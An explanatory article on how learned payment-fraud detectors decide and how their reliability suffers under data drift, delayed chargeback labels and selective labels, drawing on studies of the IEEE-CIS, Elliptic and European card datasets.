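# Reliability of learned fraud-detection agents when fraud patterns change

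## How does a learned fraud detector decide on a payment, and when is it reliable?

Payment fraud detection separates an account holder's own payments from those somebody else made with stolen card or account details. Banks, card networks and online shops leave most of it to software, because a shop must answer its customer almost at once and no staff could read every payment. The oldest systems follow rules that fraud analysts write. Learned detectors instead learn from records of past payments. Most are classifiers, which give each payment a fraud score. Others are reinforcement-learning agents, which learn from rewards whether to approve or decline a payment. The newest are language-model agents, which work from a written description of the payment.

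Every learned fraud detector learns from past payments and then judges new ones, while customers' shopping habits and criminals' methods keep changing. How much these changes affect its errors depends first on at what point in a payment it runs and what it computes there.

### From checkout to chargeback

Suppose someone orders headphones for $80 from an online shop and types in a card number. Three companies handle the payment: the acquirer, which is the shop's bank; the card network, such as Visa or Mastercard; and the issuer, which is the bank that gave out the card. According to Mastercard's *Chargebacks Made Simple Guide* (2023), authorization begins when the acquirer sends the request to the network. The network finds the issuer, checks the card's security features and passes on the purchase information. The issuer approves or declines, and the answer travels back the same way to the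 shop. Clearing usually follows within a day, when the acquirer submits the purchase through the network and the issuer prepares it for the customer's statement.

A model can act at several points along this route. The payment company Stripe runs one on the merchant's side that by default blocks payments it rates as high risk. In the example record in Stripe's *Transaction risk prevention*, a payment with a risk score of 92 never reaches the card network. Visa scores every payment that crosses its network and sends the score to the issuer, whose own rules can decline the riskiest ones. The marketplace eBay checks payments both before and after authorization. *Dual-Stream LLM-Guided Reward Design for Reject-Inference-Aware Reinforcement Learning* (Qu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that examines every payment before the request goes to the issuer, and afterwards re-examines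 the ones it let through.

Some models score a payment only after it has gone through. Dal Pozzolo, Boracchi and colleagues, in *Credit Card Fraud Detection*, describe a system with five layers of control. The terminal checks details such as the PIN and the balance, and simple rules block the most obvious fraud. After authorization, more elaborate rules and a classifier score the payment, and human investigators phone the cardholders behind the most suspicious cases. The classifier therefore cannot stop the payment it is scoring and can only lead an investigator to block the card before the next one.

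When an online shop needs a decision during checkout, the fraud detector has only 20 to 1,000 milliseconds to make it, according to *Adaptive Fraud Detection System Using Dynamic Risk Features* (Mao, Liu and colleagues, 2018). The paper's system at Microsoft can approve a payment, reject it or send it to a reviewer. If the system takes too long, the payment generally goes through.

Now suppose that a thief ordered the headphones. The first sign may come weeks later, when the real cardholder finds the $80 on a statement and complains to the issuer. The issuer can then start a chargeback, a procedure that returns the disputed payment to the acquirer. Under Mastercard's rules, only the issuer can start one. Mastercard credits the issuer and debits the acquirer. The acquirer can accept the loss or send the payment back with evidence, and the issuer can escalate the case until Mastercard rules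 on it. The acquirer recovers the money from the shop. Under the procedure Visa (2023) describes to merchants, the acquirer deducts the amount from the shop's account and bears the loss itself only if the account cannot cover it. Visa protects a shop from fraud disputes if the customer passed Visa's authentication step.

Chargebacks also supply the labels from which a detector learns. A payment that ends in a fraud chargeback enters the training data as fraud, and a payment that goes undisputed for long enough counts as genuine. Some of these labels are wrong. For example, Visa (2024) lists a confusing merchant name as a cause of online fraud disputes, because it makes a cardholder mistake a real purchase for fraud. The labels also arrive late, since the time limit for a Visa fraud dispute is 120 days according to ServiceNow's *Reason codes supported in Dispute Rules Content Pack for Visa*.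 A declined payment never produces a chargeback label.

### The classifier and its threshold

A classifier takes a payment's features, x, and returns a score. The features include the amount, the product and the type of device. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues add summaries of the cardholder's history, such as average spending and the location of the last purchases, because a payment that looks harmless by itself may be unusual for that customer. The score estimates p(y = 1 | x), the probability of fraud given those features, where y = 1 means fraud and y = 0 means a genuine payment.

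Training adjusts the model until known frauds score high and known genuine payments score low. This is harder because fraud is rare. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues train random forests that each average the output of 100 decision trees. They give each tree all the frauds but only a small random sample of the genuine payments, so that fraud makes up enough of the data for the tree to learn from. This makes the scores too high to read as probabilities without a correction.

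The system declines every payment whose fraud score is above a threshold that someone has to choose. The issuer's possible gain and loss from approving a payment suggest where to set it. *Application of Deep Reinforcement Learning to Payment Fraud* (Vimal and Wadhwa, 2021), a paper from Mastercard, puts the issuer's revenue from a payment at close to 2% of the amount, while approving a fraud loses the whole amount. If a payment of A dollars has fraud probability p, approving it earns 0.02 × A with probability 1 − p and loses A with probability p. Approval is therefore profitable on average when p is below 0.02 / 1.02, or about 2%.

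A real threshold also has to account for other factors, especially customers who shop elsewhere after a wrongful decline. The cost rule also needs calibrated scores, meaning that about 2% of the payments scored at 2%, for example, are fraudulent. Tax, de Vries and colleagues at the travel site Booking.com point out in *Machine Learning for Fraud Detection in E-Commerce* (2021) that calibration is hard to maintain when the amount of fraud changes quickly.

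Raising the block threshold lets through more genuine payments but also more fraud. The balance between blocking genuine payments and missing fraud is called the operating point, and it depends on the business's choices as much as on the model. Stripe's *Risk setting and risk controls* explains how a shop can change its block threshold without changing the model. Hand-written rules also shift the balance. At Booking.com, the final decision combines the model's score with investigators' rules, and a new rule can cover a new kind of attack until the model learns to recognise it.

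### The reinforcement-learning agent

A classifier assesses each payment separately, whereas reinforcement learning models a sequence of decisions. Vimal and Wadhwa's agent illustrates the few basic terms used in reinforcement learning.

The state is the information the agent has when it decides. Here it consists of the features of the current payment, the share of recent genuine payments that the agent declined, and the share of recent frauds that it approved. The action is to approve or decline the payment. The reward is a number the agent receives after acting, positive for a good decision and negative for a bad one, and the designers choose its size. The policy is the rule that determines which action the agent takes in each state, and training searches for a policy that collects as much reward as possible. An episode is a fixed-length run of consecutive payments, here 500.

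The Q-value connects these terms. For a state s and an action a, it is the total future reward that the agent can expect if it takes action a now and acts as well as possible from then on:

Q(s, a) = expected value of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Here r₀ is the reward for the current payment, r₁ the reward for the next one, and so on. The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less. Vimal and Wadhwa train a neural network to estimate the Q-values of both actions. During training, the agent often picks an action at random to find out what reward it brings, but does so less often as training goes on. In testing, it takes the action with the higher Q-value.

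If γ is zero and the reward is just the money gained or lost, comparing the two Q-values gives the same cost-based threshold rule as before. If γ is greater than zero, the Q-values also reflect how an action affects later states. The agent's action doesn't affect which payment comes next in the data, so it changes later states only through the two running figures. The agent may approve a payment and decline an identical one an hour later because its recent record has changed. A classifier with fixed parameters and a fixed threshold would make the same decision both times unless the features differed.

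Some agents, such as the eBay agent of Qu and colleagues, learn a policy directly instead of learning Q-values. The eBay agent's policy gives the probability of blocking a payment, and its sequence consists of the two checkpoints that a single payment passes. Its designers can still choose an operating point by varying the threshold on that probability, as they could with a classifier.

### Measuring the errors

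If 200 of 100,000 payments are fraudulent, the prevalence is 0.2%, close to the 0.19% and 0.24% that Dal Pozzolo and colleagues found in two large sets of European online card payments. A detector that catches 140 of these frauds and wrongly declines 0.3% of the 99,800 genuine payments (299) would decline 439 payments in all.

| Measure | Definition | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | share of fraudulent payments that the system declines | 140 of 200, or 70% |
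| Missed-fraud rate | share of fraudulent payments that the system approves | 60 of 200, or 30% |
| Decline rate | share of genuine payments that the system declines | 299 of 99,800, or 0.3% |
| Block rate | share of all payments that the system declines | 439 of 100,000, or 0.44% |
| Precision | share of declined payments that are fraudulent | 140 of 439, or about 32% |
| F1 | 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) | about 44% |

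The table omits accuracy, the share of correct decisions, because a system that approved every payment would score higher than this detector while stopping no fraud. That system would be right 99.8% of the time, compared with 99.64% for the detector.

F1 combines precision and recall into one number that is high only when both are high, but it describes a single threshold. PR-AUC covers all thresholds by measuring the area under the curve of precision against recall as the threshold moves from strict to lax. A detector that scored payments at random would have a PR-AUC about equal to the prevalence of fraud, here 0.2%, so a value that looks poor may be a good one.

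One stolen $2,000 laptop matters more than ten stolen $5 subscriptions, so dollar-weighted precision measures the share of declined money that was fraudulent. Vimal and Wadhwa use "fraud rate" for the fraud that their agent approves, while Mao and colleagues use it for prevalence, which does not depend on the detector.

### What reliability means

A detector is reliable if its errors stay acceptable, at a predictable operating point, after the period it was trained on. The operating point needs to be predictable because people plan around it. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues assume, on the advice of their industrial partner, that investigators can check 100 cards a day. If a detector suddenly raises 300 alerts in a day, most will go unchecked. If it raises only ten, investigators can't tell from the count whether fraud has fallen or the detector is missing it.

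A detector with a good average score can still be unreliable in some months. Qu and colleagues tested eBay's production model, a classifier built from decision trees, on payments from April to July 2026. At a recall of 80%, its dollar-weighted precision was 47.09% over the four months, but it fell from 61.27% in April to 19.27% in May. For each dollar of fraud it stopped, the model turned away about 63 cents of genuine purchases in April and $4.19 in May.

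These figures already allow for a bank resetting its threshold when conditions change. Qu and colleagues evaluated each month separately at the target recall, which requires a threshold chosen for that month. Nobody could have known that threshold until the fraud reports were in. With a threshold fixed in advance, recall could have changed too.

### What changes when payments change

Drift is any change over time in p(x, y), the joint distribution of features and fraud labels. Mao and colleagues count it as drift when the distance between the distributions at two successive times exceeds a chosen limit. There are two ways to take the joint distribution apart:

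p(x, y) = p(x) × p(y | x) = p(y) × p(x | y)

The distribution of payment features, p(x), can change. For example, an advertising campaign can shift customers from one product to another. If each kind of payment is as risky as before, p(y | x) does not change and the old scores remain correct in principle. However, the block rate can still rise if more payments are now of high-scoring kinds, and the model may have to score kinds of payment that had few examples in its training data.

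Concept drift is a change in p(y | x), so that the same features imply a different probability of fraud than before. If thieves discover that a certain gift card is easy to resell, an order for it becomes more likely to be fraudulent than it was last month, but a model trained on last month's payments still gives it the same score.

Prevalence, or p(y), can also change, and its effect on precision is easy to underestimate. In the example above, let the number of frauds fall from 200 to 100 while the model, its threshold and the typical look of both fraudulent and genuine payments stay the same. Recall remains 70%, so the detector catches 70 frauds. The decline rate remains 0.3%, so it declines 300 genuine payments. Precision is now 70 out of 370, or about 19%, down from 32%. The general rule is simplest in odds:

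fraud : genuine among declined payments = (recall / decline rate) × (fraud : genuine among all payments)

When fraud becomes half as common but is otherwise unchanged, the model still tells fraud from genuine payments as well as before, and honest customers face as many wrongful declines. A fall in precision therefore does not prove that a detector is out of date. The scores do lose their calibration, because a payment that should have scored 40% should now score 25%. So a pure change in prevalence alters p(y | x), even though the ranking of payments stays the same.

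The same arithmetic makes it risky to compare precision across datasets. Vimal and Wadhwa tested their agent on two public datasets, one with 0.17% fraud and the other with 3.5%. A detector that catches 70% of fraud and declines 0.3% of legitimate payments would have a precision of about 29% on the first and 89% on the second. Prevalence alone could explain eBay's poor result in May only if the fraudulent share of the money had fallen to less than a sixth of its April level. Qu and colleagues attribute the monthly swings to a changing mix of fraud.

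Drift also differs in its timing, which often suggests the cause. Tax and colleagues associate abrupt change with the shop, such as when a new checkout page goes live and the data look different from that hour on. An update to another model can also cause abrupt change. If a better detector at login starts to catch one group of thieves, that group no longer reaches the detector at payment. Fraudsters tend to cause gradual change, since they repeat the attacks that work and drop those that fail. Some change recurs, either with the seasons or because fraudsters retry an old trick to see whether it is still blocked.

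A new fraud type is a harder case, because the training data contain no examples of it. Suppose that 50 of the 200 frauds in the example belong to a new type, and that the detector catches 10% of these and 70% of the rest. Recall falls to 55%. The decline rate stays at 0.3%, so honest customers notice no change. The bank can measure the block rate the same day, but it falls only from 0.44% to 0.41%.

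## How do payment data change, and how much does an unchanged classifier lose?

Most of the change in payment data comes from genuine customers, because they make nearly all the payments. They spend differently at weekends and before holidays, switch shops and take up new ways to pay, such as contactless cards. Merchants also launch products, enter new countries and redesign their checkout pages. Tax and colleagues give COVID-19 as an example of an event that follows no regular schedule. A shop often tries a new checkout page on a fraction of its customers first, so even an abrupt change can enter the data in stages.

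Customers' habits change mostly for reasons unrelated to fraud detection, but fraudsters change their tactics in response to the detector.

A frozen model, whose parameters stay fixed while it is in use, classifies new payments using what it learned from old ones. But studies that measured both data changes and performance losses have found large changes without large losses.

### How different is one day from another?

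If a model can identify which of two days a payment came from, payments on those days must differ. Lucas, Portier and colleagues (2019) used this idea in *Dataset shift quantification for credit card fraud detection* to measure changes in p(x), the distribution of payment features. Their data were face-to-face payments with Belgian cards over the 92 days from March to May 2015. The features included the cardholder's age, the amount, the type of shop and whether the customer entered a PIN or paid contactless.

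For each pair of days, Lucas and colleagues trained a random forest on 20,000 payments from each day to tell which day a payment came from, then tested it on 10,000 other payments, half from each day. They scored it with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is about 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect classification. They used the scores for the 4,186 pairs as distances between days, and a clustering algorithm grouped the days that were close together.

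The days fell into four groups that match the Belgian calendar almost exactly: ordinary working days, Saturdays with most Fridays, Sundays with public holidays, and weekdays in the Easter school holidays. Much of the shift in these data was therefore recurring. A full year of training data would include all four kinds of day, which one ordinary week would not.

Lucas and colleagues then tested fraud detection itself by training a classifier on seven days of payments, skipping the next seven to allow for the time investigators need to check alerts, and testing it on the seven after that. Over five successive test weeks, the PR-AUC was 0.190, 0.288, 0.131, 0.256 and 0.131. The gap between training and testing was the same each time, so it cannot explain why the PR-AUC was more than twice as high in the best week as in the worst.

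The calendar does not explain the swing either. The last two test weeks both fell in the Easter holidays, and both classifiers had trained on ordinary weeks, yet one had a PR-AUC of 0.256 and the other 0.131. When Lucas and colleagues added the type of day as a feature, the average PR-AUC rose only from 0.199 to 0.204, and PR-AUC fell in two of the five weeks. They do not report how common fraud was in each week, and changes in prevalence could account for part of the swing.

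### Opposite findings from the same payments

Several recent studies use the IEEE-CIS dataset, which contains 590,540 online card payments from about six months, 3.5% of them fraudulent. The IEEE Computational Intelligence Society released it in 2019 for a Kaggle competition. Two studies from 2026 found that many of the dataset's features shift over time, but they disagree about whether this harms fraud detection.

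*Does Explainability Survive Data Drift?* (Ozechi, 2026) mainly studies whether explanations of a detector's decisions stay accurate, but it also measures detection. Ozechi trained on the first 60% of the payments and divided the rest into four windows of 59,054 payments, each about three weeks long. Depending on the window, 54% to 70% of the 376 features showed a statistically significant shift, but with samples this large, even tiny differences count as significant. The average divergence between old and new feature distributions stayed below 0.002, on a scale where 0 means identical.

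The detector was an Isolation Forest, which identifies unusual payments and is trained without fraud labels. It repeatedly splits the data at random values of random features until each payment is isolated. An unusual payment takes few splits to isolate, so it gets a high score. Ozechi trained one model on the first 60% of the payments and left it unchanged, and trained four others, each on one later window.

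From the first window to the last, F1 fell by 24% to 30% across the five models and PR-AUC fell by 45% to 49%. The unchanged model's F1 fell from 0.27 to 0.20. Retraining helped a little, giving F1 scores 6.4% to 9.5% higher and PR-AUC scores 1.2% to 8.8% higher than the unchanged model's, but the retrained models' scores also fell from window to window.

This decline is probably not due to ageing, because even the model trained on the last window did worse on that window than on payments from two months earlier. More likely, fraud in the later windows stood out less from genuine payments. The drop in the fraud rate, from 4.32% in the first window to 3.75% in the last, explains only a small part of the decline. By the odds rule in the previous section, that drop alone would reduce precision at any given recall by at most 14%.

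The gap between the unchanged and retrained models, which was below 10%, better estimates how much the unchanged model lost through age. This estimate is still rough, because Ozechi tested some retrained models on payments older than their training data, which no bank could do in practice.

Dasari (2026), in *When to Retrain*, screened for datasets in which drift clearly harms a model, to compare rules for retraining. The IEEE-CIS payment dataset failed the screening. Dasari split the payments at the midpoint and found that 190 of 428 features had shifted, but the loss in performance was absent or inconsistent across time offsets.

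Since both studies used the same payments, the difference must come from the model, the metric or the way they divided the data. Dasari used a linear classifier trained on fraud labels and measured its error rate, the share of its decisions that were wrong. The error rate hardly changes when the classifier misses more fraud. If recall fell from 60% to 50% on these data, it would rise by only 0.35 percentage points. The error rate is also noisy. An automatic drift alarm that monitored the errors used up its whole retraining budget on false alarms before the midpoint in 51 of 54 trial settings.

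Ozechi's paper contains a result much like Dasari's. Ozechi also trained a random forest with fraud labels on the same first 60% of payments used for the Isolation Forests. Its ROC-AUC did not drop significantly in any of the four windows. ROC-AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen fraud scores higher than a randomly chosen genuine payment, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

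This comparison still leaves two possible explanations, because when fraud is rare, ROC-AUC can stay high even if many false alarms rank above the frauds. If 200 of 100,000 payments are fraudulent and a model ranks them all above every genuine payment, its ROC-AUC is 1. If 1% of the genuine payments then move above all the frauds, ROC-AUC falls only to 0.99. But investigators working down the list would meet about 1,000 false alarms before the first fraud, and precision could not exceed 17%. The random forest might therefore have lost precision without a visible fall in ROC-AUC.

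*When Does Shapley-Guided Ensembling Help?* (Uddin, 2026) provides the missing comparison by testing a classifier trained on fraud labels on the same later payments and measuring its PR-AUC. Uddin used XGBoost, a common method that builds decision trees one after another, each correcting the errors of those before it. On Ozechi's first two windows, XGBoost models trained on earlier payments scored 0.559 and 0.532. Uddin divided the last two windows into five consecutive blocks, on which a model trained on the first 60% of the data scored 0.424, 0.562, 0.468, 0.488 and 0.565.

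| Study | Model | Learns from fraud labels? | Metric | Result on later payments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ozechi | Isolation Forest | No | PR-AUC | Fell by 45% to 49% from first to last window |
| Ozechi | Random forest | Yes | ROC-AUC | No significant drop |
| Dasari | Linear classifier | Yes | Error rate | Loss absent or inconsistent |
| Uddin | XGBoost | Yes | PR-AUC | Rose and fell, highest in the final block |

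The type of model therefore explains most of the conflict. An Isolation Forest scores a payment only by how unusual it looks. Tax and colleagues warn that genuine customers also make unusual payments whenever their behaviour or the shop changes, so an anomaly detector can raise a burst of false alarms after every new release. A classifier trained on labels can give little weight to a feature that shifts but does not help predict fraud. The time split seems to matter less, since Ozechi's and Uddin's results cover the same weeks.

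The choice of metric mainly affects how large the swings in performance look. Uddin's PR-AUC differed by a quarter between the worst and best blocks, while an error rate would barely have changed. Some of that difference may be chance, because the 95% interval for the whole test period already runs from 0.449 to 0.555. Some of it is associated with the fraud rate. In three further tests comparing XGBoost's scores in consecutive windows, PR-AUC moved in the same direction as the fraud rate each time. In the first test, the fraud rate fell from 3.96% to 3.55% and PR-AUC fell from 0.547 to 0.457. The lower fraud rate alone could have reduced PR-AUC by at most 11%, so it doesn't explain the whole 17% drop.

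XGBoost had also begun to overestimate the probability of fraud somewhat. Among the riskiest fifteenth of the test payments, it predicted a fraud rate of 35.2%, but the actual rate was 30.8%. A bank that declined payments by the cost rule in the previous section would have turned away some customers because of this error.

Some models trained on labels lose more performance than others on later payments. Uddin (2026) reports in *A Regulatory Governance Framework for AI-Driven Financial Fraud Detection in U.S. Banking* that ROC-AUC on later IEEE-CIS payments fell by 0.002 for XGBoost and by 0.063 for an LSTM, a neural network designed for sequences. ROC-AUC is a lenient measure, so XGBoost's precision could still have fallen by more.

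Ozechi also concludes that these data contain no detectable concept drift, meaning that the link between features and fraud stayed the same. The evidence for this conclusion is weaker than the evidence for the feature shift. Ozechi tested whether knowing the fraud label helps a model identify which period a payment came from, and found that it did not. But about 96% of the payments in every window are genuine, so the label could improve the model's accuracy only slightly even if fraud had changed considerably.

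### A sudden change from outside

Bitcoin transactions show the effect of a more drastic change. In 2019 the blockchain analytics company Elliptic released a dataset of 203,769 transactions from 49 periods of about two weeks each. Of these, 46,564 are labelled licit or illicit. Bitcoin transactions are not card payments, but the task is similar because a classifier must learn from old labelled transactions which new ones are fraudulent.

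*When Graph Structure Becomes a Liability* (Maganti, 2026) re-examined the common finding that graph neural networks do best on this dataset. These networks combine a transaction's features with those of the transactions it received money from or sent money to. Maganti trained the models on the first 34 periods, hid all later transactions during training, and tested on the last 15. Over the whole test period, a plain random forest reached an F1 of 0.821, while GraphSAGE, the best of the graph networks, reached 0.689.

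Both numbers hide a collapse partway through. In early 2019, according to Maganti, major exchanges tightened their controls against money laundering, police closed several darknet markets, and falling prices made some kinds of fraud less attractive. The fraudulent share of labelled transactions dropped from 11.1% in period 42 to 1.8% in period 43, and reached 0.3% in period 46. Maganti gives these results for GraphSAGE:

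| Period | Fraudulent share | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 | 13.6% | 83.4% | 0.784 |
| 38 | 14.7% | 57.7% | 0.510 |
| 42 | 11.1% | 36.0% | 0.346 |
| 43 | 1.8% | 5.6% | 0.016 |
| 49 | 11.8% | 4.0% | 0.027 |

Average F1 was 0.381 in periods 35 to 42 and 0.028 from period 43 on. These figures must come from different training runs than the overall F1 of 0.689, because recall in the separate periods is too low to produce the 67% overall recall used to calculate that score. Maganti found the same drop after period 42 in every model, including the random forest, so its timing is still informative.

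The results do not fit well with Maganti's explanation for the collapse, which is that fraud became rare while fraudulent transactions looked much as before. A drop in prevalence alone would lower precision but not recall, yet recall fell from 36% to under 6% in one step. By period 49, fraud was as common as in training, but recall was still 4%. Only 2% of the transactions GraphSAGE flagged in that period were fraudulent, compared with the 11.8% expected from random flagging.

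A new threshold would not have restored the model's performance either. Maganti also reports average precision, a way of calculating PR-AUC, which does not depend on any one threshold. It fell from 0.483 before the break to 0.031 after it. Fraud made up about 3.7% of the labelled transactions in those last seven periods, so the model ranked transactions no better than chance.

The fraud that remained must have looked different from the fraud in the training data. Maganti disputes this because the overall distribution of features hardly moved, but fraud that makes up a few per cent of transactions or less can change completely without much effect on that distribution. The table also shows that the model's performance was declining well before the break. Its F1 more than halved between periods 35 and 42, while the fraudulent share stayed above 10% in all three periods listed.

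The single score for the whole test period hides this because most of the test fraud came early. Periods 35 to 42 contain 793 of the 1,044 fraudulent test transactions. A detector that caught all 793, missed every fraud in the last seven periods and raised no false alarms would have an F1 of 0.86, which is higher than the score of Maganti's best model. Maganti checked six earlier results on this dataset, and all report only one score for the whole test period.

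*Leakage Safe Graph Features for Interpretable Fraud Detection in Temporal Transaction Networks* (2026) also reports that performance falls in later periods. A random forest's average precision fell from 0.925 on validation data to 0.537 on later test data. Its ROC-AUC fell only from 0.977 to 0.853, so that metric alone would make the decline look much smaller.

### Why random test sets hide the loss

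Developers often test a model by shuffling their payment data, training on 80% of it and testing on the other 20%. This is reasonable if payments are independent of each other and nothing changes over time. Payment data don't meet these conditions, so shuffling gives the model information that it would not have in use.

Suppose a thief makes five purchases with a stolen card in one afternoon. A random split will probably put four in the training data, labelled as fraud, and leave one for the test. The model can then catch that one because it resembles the other four. In reality, the bank would have to judge all five before the cardholder complained about any of them. A random split also gives the model training examples from every week it is tested on, so no season, checkout page or fraud type is new to it.

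Uddin compared random and chronological splits of the IEEE-CIS data. XGBoost reached a PR-AUC of 0.854 with the random split but only 0.510 with the chronological split, in which every test payment comes after the training period. A graph neural network's PR-AUC fell from 0.654 to 0.312. Fraud was about equally common in both test sets, so prevalence does not explain the drop. Uddin suspects that related payments by the same card ended up on both sides of the random split, but did not test this, for example by keeping all of a card's payments on one side.

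XGBoost probably could not have reached 0.854 on new payments even on its first day in use, so the fall from 0.854 to 0.510 does not measure the effect of ageing. If the model had been ageing that fast, its score should have kept falling during the test period, but it was highest in the final block.

Random splits can also lead a team to choose the wrong model. *TabReD* (2024) compared random and chronological test sets on tabular data from several industries, including delivery times and house prices. On six datasets, XGBoost's lead over simple neural networks shrank when the test data came from a later period. One possible reason is that XGBoost was better at exploiting information that a random split leaks into the training data.

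Seeing future data during training can also lower a model's score, so a test that mixes past and future can overstate or understate performance. When Maganti let GraphSAGE train with the links and features of test-period transactions, but not their labels, its F1 on the test period was 0.294, compared with 0.689 when those transactions were hidden during training.

Besides splitting the data chronologically, developers need to score the model separately for each period. The Elliptic results show why, as does the eBay model described in the previous section, whose precision on real payments swung from month to month. Developers must also train only on labels that the bank would already have had. Lucas and colleagues left a week between training and testing for this reason. Uddin left no gap, so the labels used to tune the model run right up to the first test payment, although a cardholder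 may take weeks to report a fraud.

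## Why does a fraud system learn of its mistakes late or never, and can it notice them sooner?

A fraud detector decides on a payment in less than a second, but the bank may not learn for months whether the decision was right, and for most declined payments it never does. Until payments are labeled as fraud or legitimate, the bank can't train the detector on them or count its errors, so the detector can get worse for weeks before anyone notices.

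### Two sources of labels

The quickest labels come from investigators' calls to cardholders, which often bring an answer the same day. The investigators also check the card's other recent payments, so one call can produce several labels. But they have time for only a few cards. In the larger dataset that Dal Pozzolo and colleagues studied, customers made about 185,000 payments a day, and investigators could check only 100 cards.

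Labels for the other payments depend on cardholders reporting fraud. Some check their account every few days, and others wait for the statement. The bank then needs time to process a dispute. A fraud that the cardholder never notices ends up labelled as genuine.

Estimates of this delay range from a week to half a year. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues give one month as an example, but assume 7 or 15 days in their experiments. The wait can be much longer, because Visa allows fraud disputes for up to 120 days. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (Solozobov, 2026) reports that payment companies commonly wait 120 days or more before they evaluate a fraud model. Its companion paper, *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (Solozobov, 2026), gives a range of 30 to 180 days, but no measurements to support it. A bank that waited 120 days before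 trusting its labels would train its model on payments at least four months old.

### Declined payments leave no label

Cardholders will probably report a fraudulent payment sooner or later if the detector approves it. But when the detector declines a genuine payment, there is nothing to dispute, and the customer may just use another card. Labels that exist only for approved payments are called selective labels. They are a problem for any detector that blocks payments, but not for Dal Pozzolo and colleagues' classifier, which scores payments that have already gone through.

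Selective labels distort the measured error rates. In the earlier example, the detector faces 200 frauds among 100,000 payments, catches 140 and wrongly declines 299 genuine payments. If the bank counts only approved payments, it finds 60 missed frauds, no caught frauds and no wrongful declines, so both recall and the rate of wrongful declines appear to be zero.

Now suppose that investigators check a random tenth of the declined payments and find 14 frauds and 30 genuine payments. If the bank adds these to its other labels without adjustment, recall appears to be 14 out of 74, or 19%, when it is actually 70%. The decline rate appears to be 0.03% instead of 0.3%. To correct this, the bank can count each checked payment ten times, because each had a one-in-ten chance of being checked. This method, called inverse-propensity weighting, gives 140 caught frauds against 60 missed ones, which is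 the correct recall of 70%.

In *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels*, Prati and de Faria (2026) tested both ways of counting on 284,807 real card payments with real fraud labels. They simulated the selection by hiding the labels of 90% of the payments that their model declined. Simple counting underestimated recall by about 42 percentage points on average, while weighting came within half a point. Their model was poor and declined about a quarter of all payments, so the error could be smaller for a better detector.

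Weighting also needs enough frauds to work. Prati and de Faria gave older payments less influence to make the estimate more current, but this left the estimate based on the equivalent of fewer than two frauds. The weighted recall was 29 points too low on average and varied widely between runs.

Selective labels also affect training. A new model trained only on approved payments learns from the 60 frauds that the old detector missed but not from the 140 that it caught. It may then fail to recognise the frauds that the old detector was good at blocking. A bank can obtain some of the missing labels by approving a few risky payments. The eBay agent instead received a special reward for blocked payments.

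### Training on early and late labels

Most fraud research assumes that the label of every payment arrives by the next day. Dal Pozzolo, Boracchi and colleagues, in *Credit Card Fraud Detection and Concept-Drift Adaptation with Delayed Supervised Information*, proposed a more realistic model in 2015 and extended it in their 2018 paper. It describes each day t as follows:

1. The classifier trained the evening before gives each of the day's payments a fraud probability.
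2. Investigators check the k riskiest, where k is 100. Their answers are the feedback, Fₜ.
3. The bank receives the labels of all payments made δ days earlier, Dₜ₋δ. In the main experiments, δ is 7.
4. The bank retrains the classifier for the next day.

The model makes all of a day's late labels arrive together, which is a simplification. It does capture the important fact that in real systems the classifier's own alerts determine which recent payments get a label.

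For the retraining step, the obvious choice is to pool all the labels and train one classifier. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues instead train one random forest on feedback and another on delayed labels, then average their probabilities:

P(fraud | x) = ½ × P_feedback(fraud | x) + ½ × P_delayed(fraud | x)

The 2015 study tested this on 29 million European card payments. The 2018 study used 76.6 million online payments from 432 days between September 2013 and May 2015. Its main measure is alert precision, the share of the 100 riskiest payments each day that are fraudulent. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues report these averages:

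| Training data | Alert precision, 2013–14 | Alert precision, 2014–15 | ROC-AUC, 2014–15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delayed labels only | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.94 |
| Feedback and delayed labels, pooled | 0.54 | 0.61 | 0.91 |
| All labels of the past week, without delay | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.96 |
| Feedback only | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.87 |
| Two separate classifiers, averaged | 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.94 |

No bank could build the classifier that has all labels of the past week. It learns from about as many payments as the classifier with only delayed labels, but its payments are a week more recent. The difference in alert precision between the two, 6 to 8 percentage points, is therefore a fair estimate of how much a week's delay reduces precision. A delay of 120 days could lower it more, but neither study tested one that long.

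The averaged classifiers beat this ideal one partly because their feedback goes back 15 days instead of seven. Another reason is that feedback consists mostly of payments that looked risky, which are the ones the classifier has to rank correctly to produce good alerts. A classifier trained only on feedback does much worse on ordinary payments, as its low ROC-AUC shows.

Several alerts may concern the same stolen card, so Dal Pozzolo and colleagues also count by card. Of every 100 cards that investigators checked in 2014–15, 37 were fraudulent with the averaged classifiers and 25 with the pooled one. When investigators could check 300 cards a day instead of 100, the averaged classifiers found 48% of the fraudulent cards they could have found, up from 40%. These results also varied from day to day. They were highest in February 2015, when fraud was most common, and low in October 2014, when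 it was rarest.

In a further experiment with a label delay of 15 days, a classifier that was never updated found 23 fraudulent cards per 100 in 2014–15. A classifier retrained daily on delayed labels found 24, and the averaged pair found 38. In 2013–14 the figures were 20, 24 and 38. Most of the benefit of daily updates therefore came from the investigators' labels.

Dal Pozzolo and colleagues tested how sudden change affects the classifiers by joining payments from months that were far apart. In the 2015 study, they placed payments from September 2014 directly after those from October 2013. Alert precision fell from 0.76 to 0.39 for the pooled classifier and from 0.79 to 0.59 for the averaged pair. In ten such streams in the 2018 study, the share of checked cards that were fraudulent fell by 7.7% for the averaged pair and by 12.5% for the classifier that used only delayed labels.

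### Why pooling works worse

Pooling dilutes the feedback with a much larger number of old labels. In the 2015 study, the pooled classifier learned from 700 recent feedback labels and 16 days of delayed labels, or about 2.6 million payments. About 300 of the 700 feedback labels were false alarms. Because each tree in the random forest is trained on only as many genuine payments as frauds, an average tree would receive fewer than one of these false alarms. Yet false alarms are especially useful for training because they are the genuine payments that are hardest for the classifier to distinguish from fraud.

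An experiment in the 2018 study by Dal Pozzolo and colleagues supports this explanation. It used eight classifiers, each trained on one day of delayed labels, and a ninth trained on feedback. Alert precision in 2014–15 was 0.66 when all nine had equal weight and 0.77 when the feedback classifier had half the total weight. Each version also chose its own alerts, so a better one had more confirmed frauds to learn from, as it would in a real bank.

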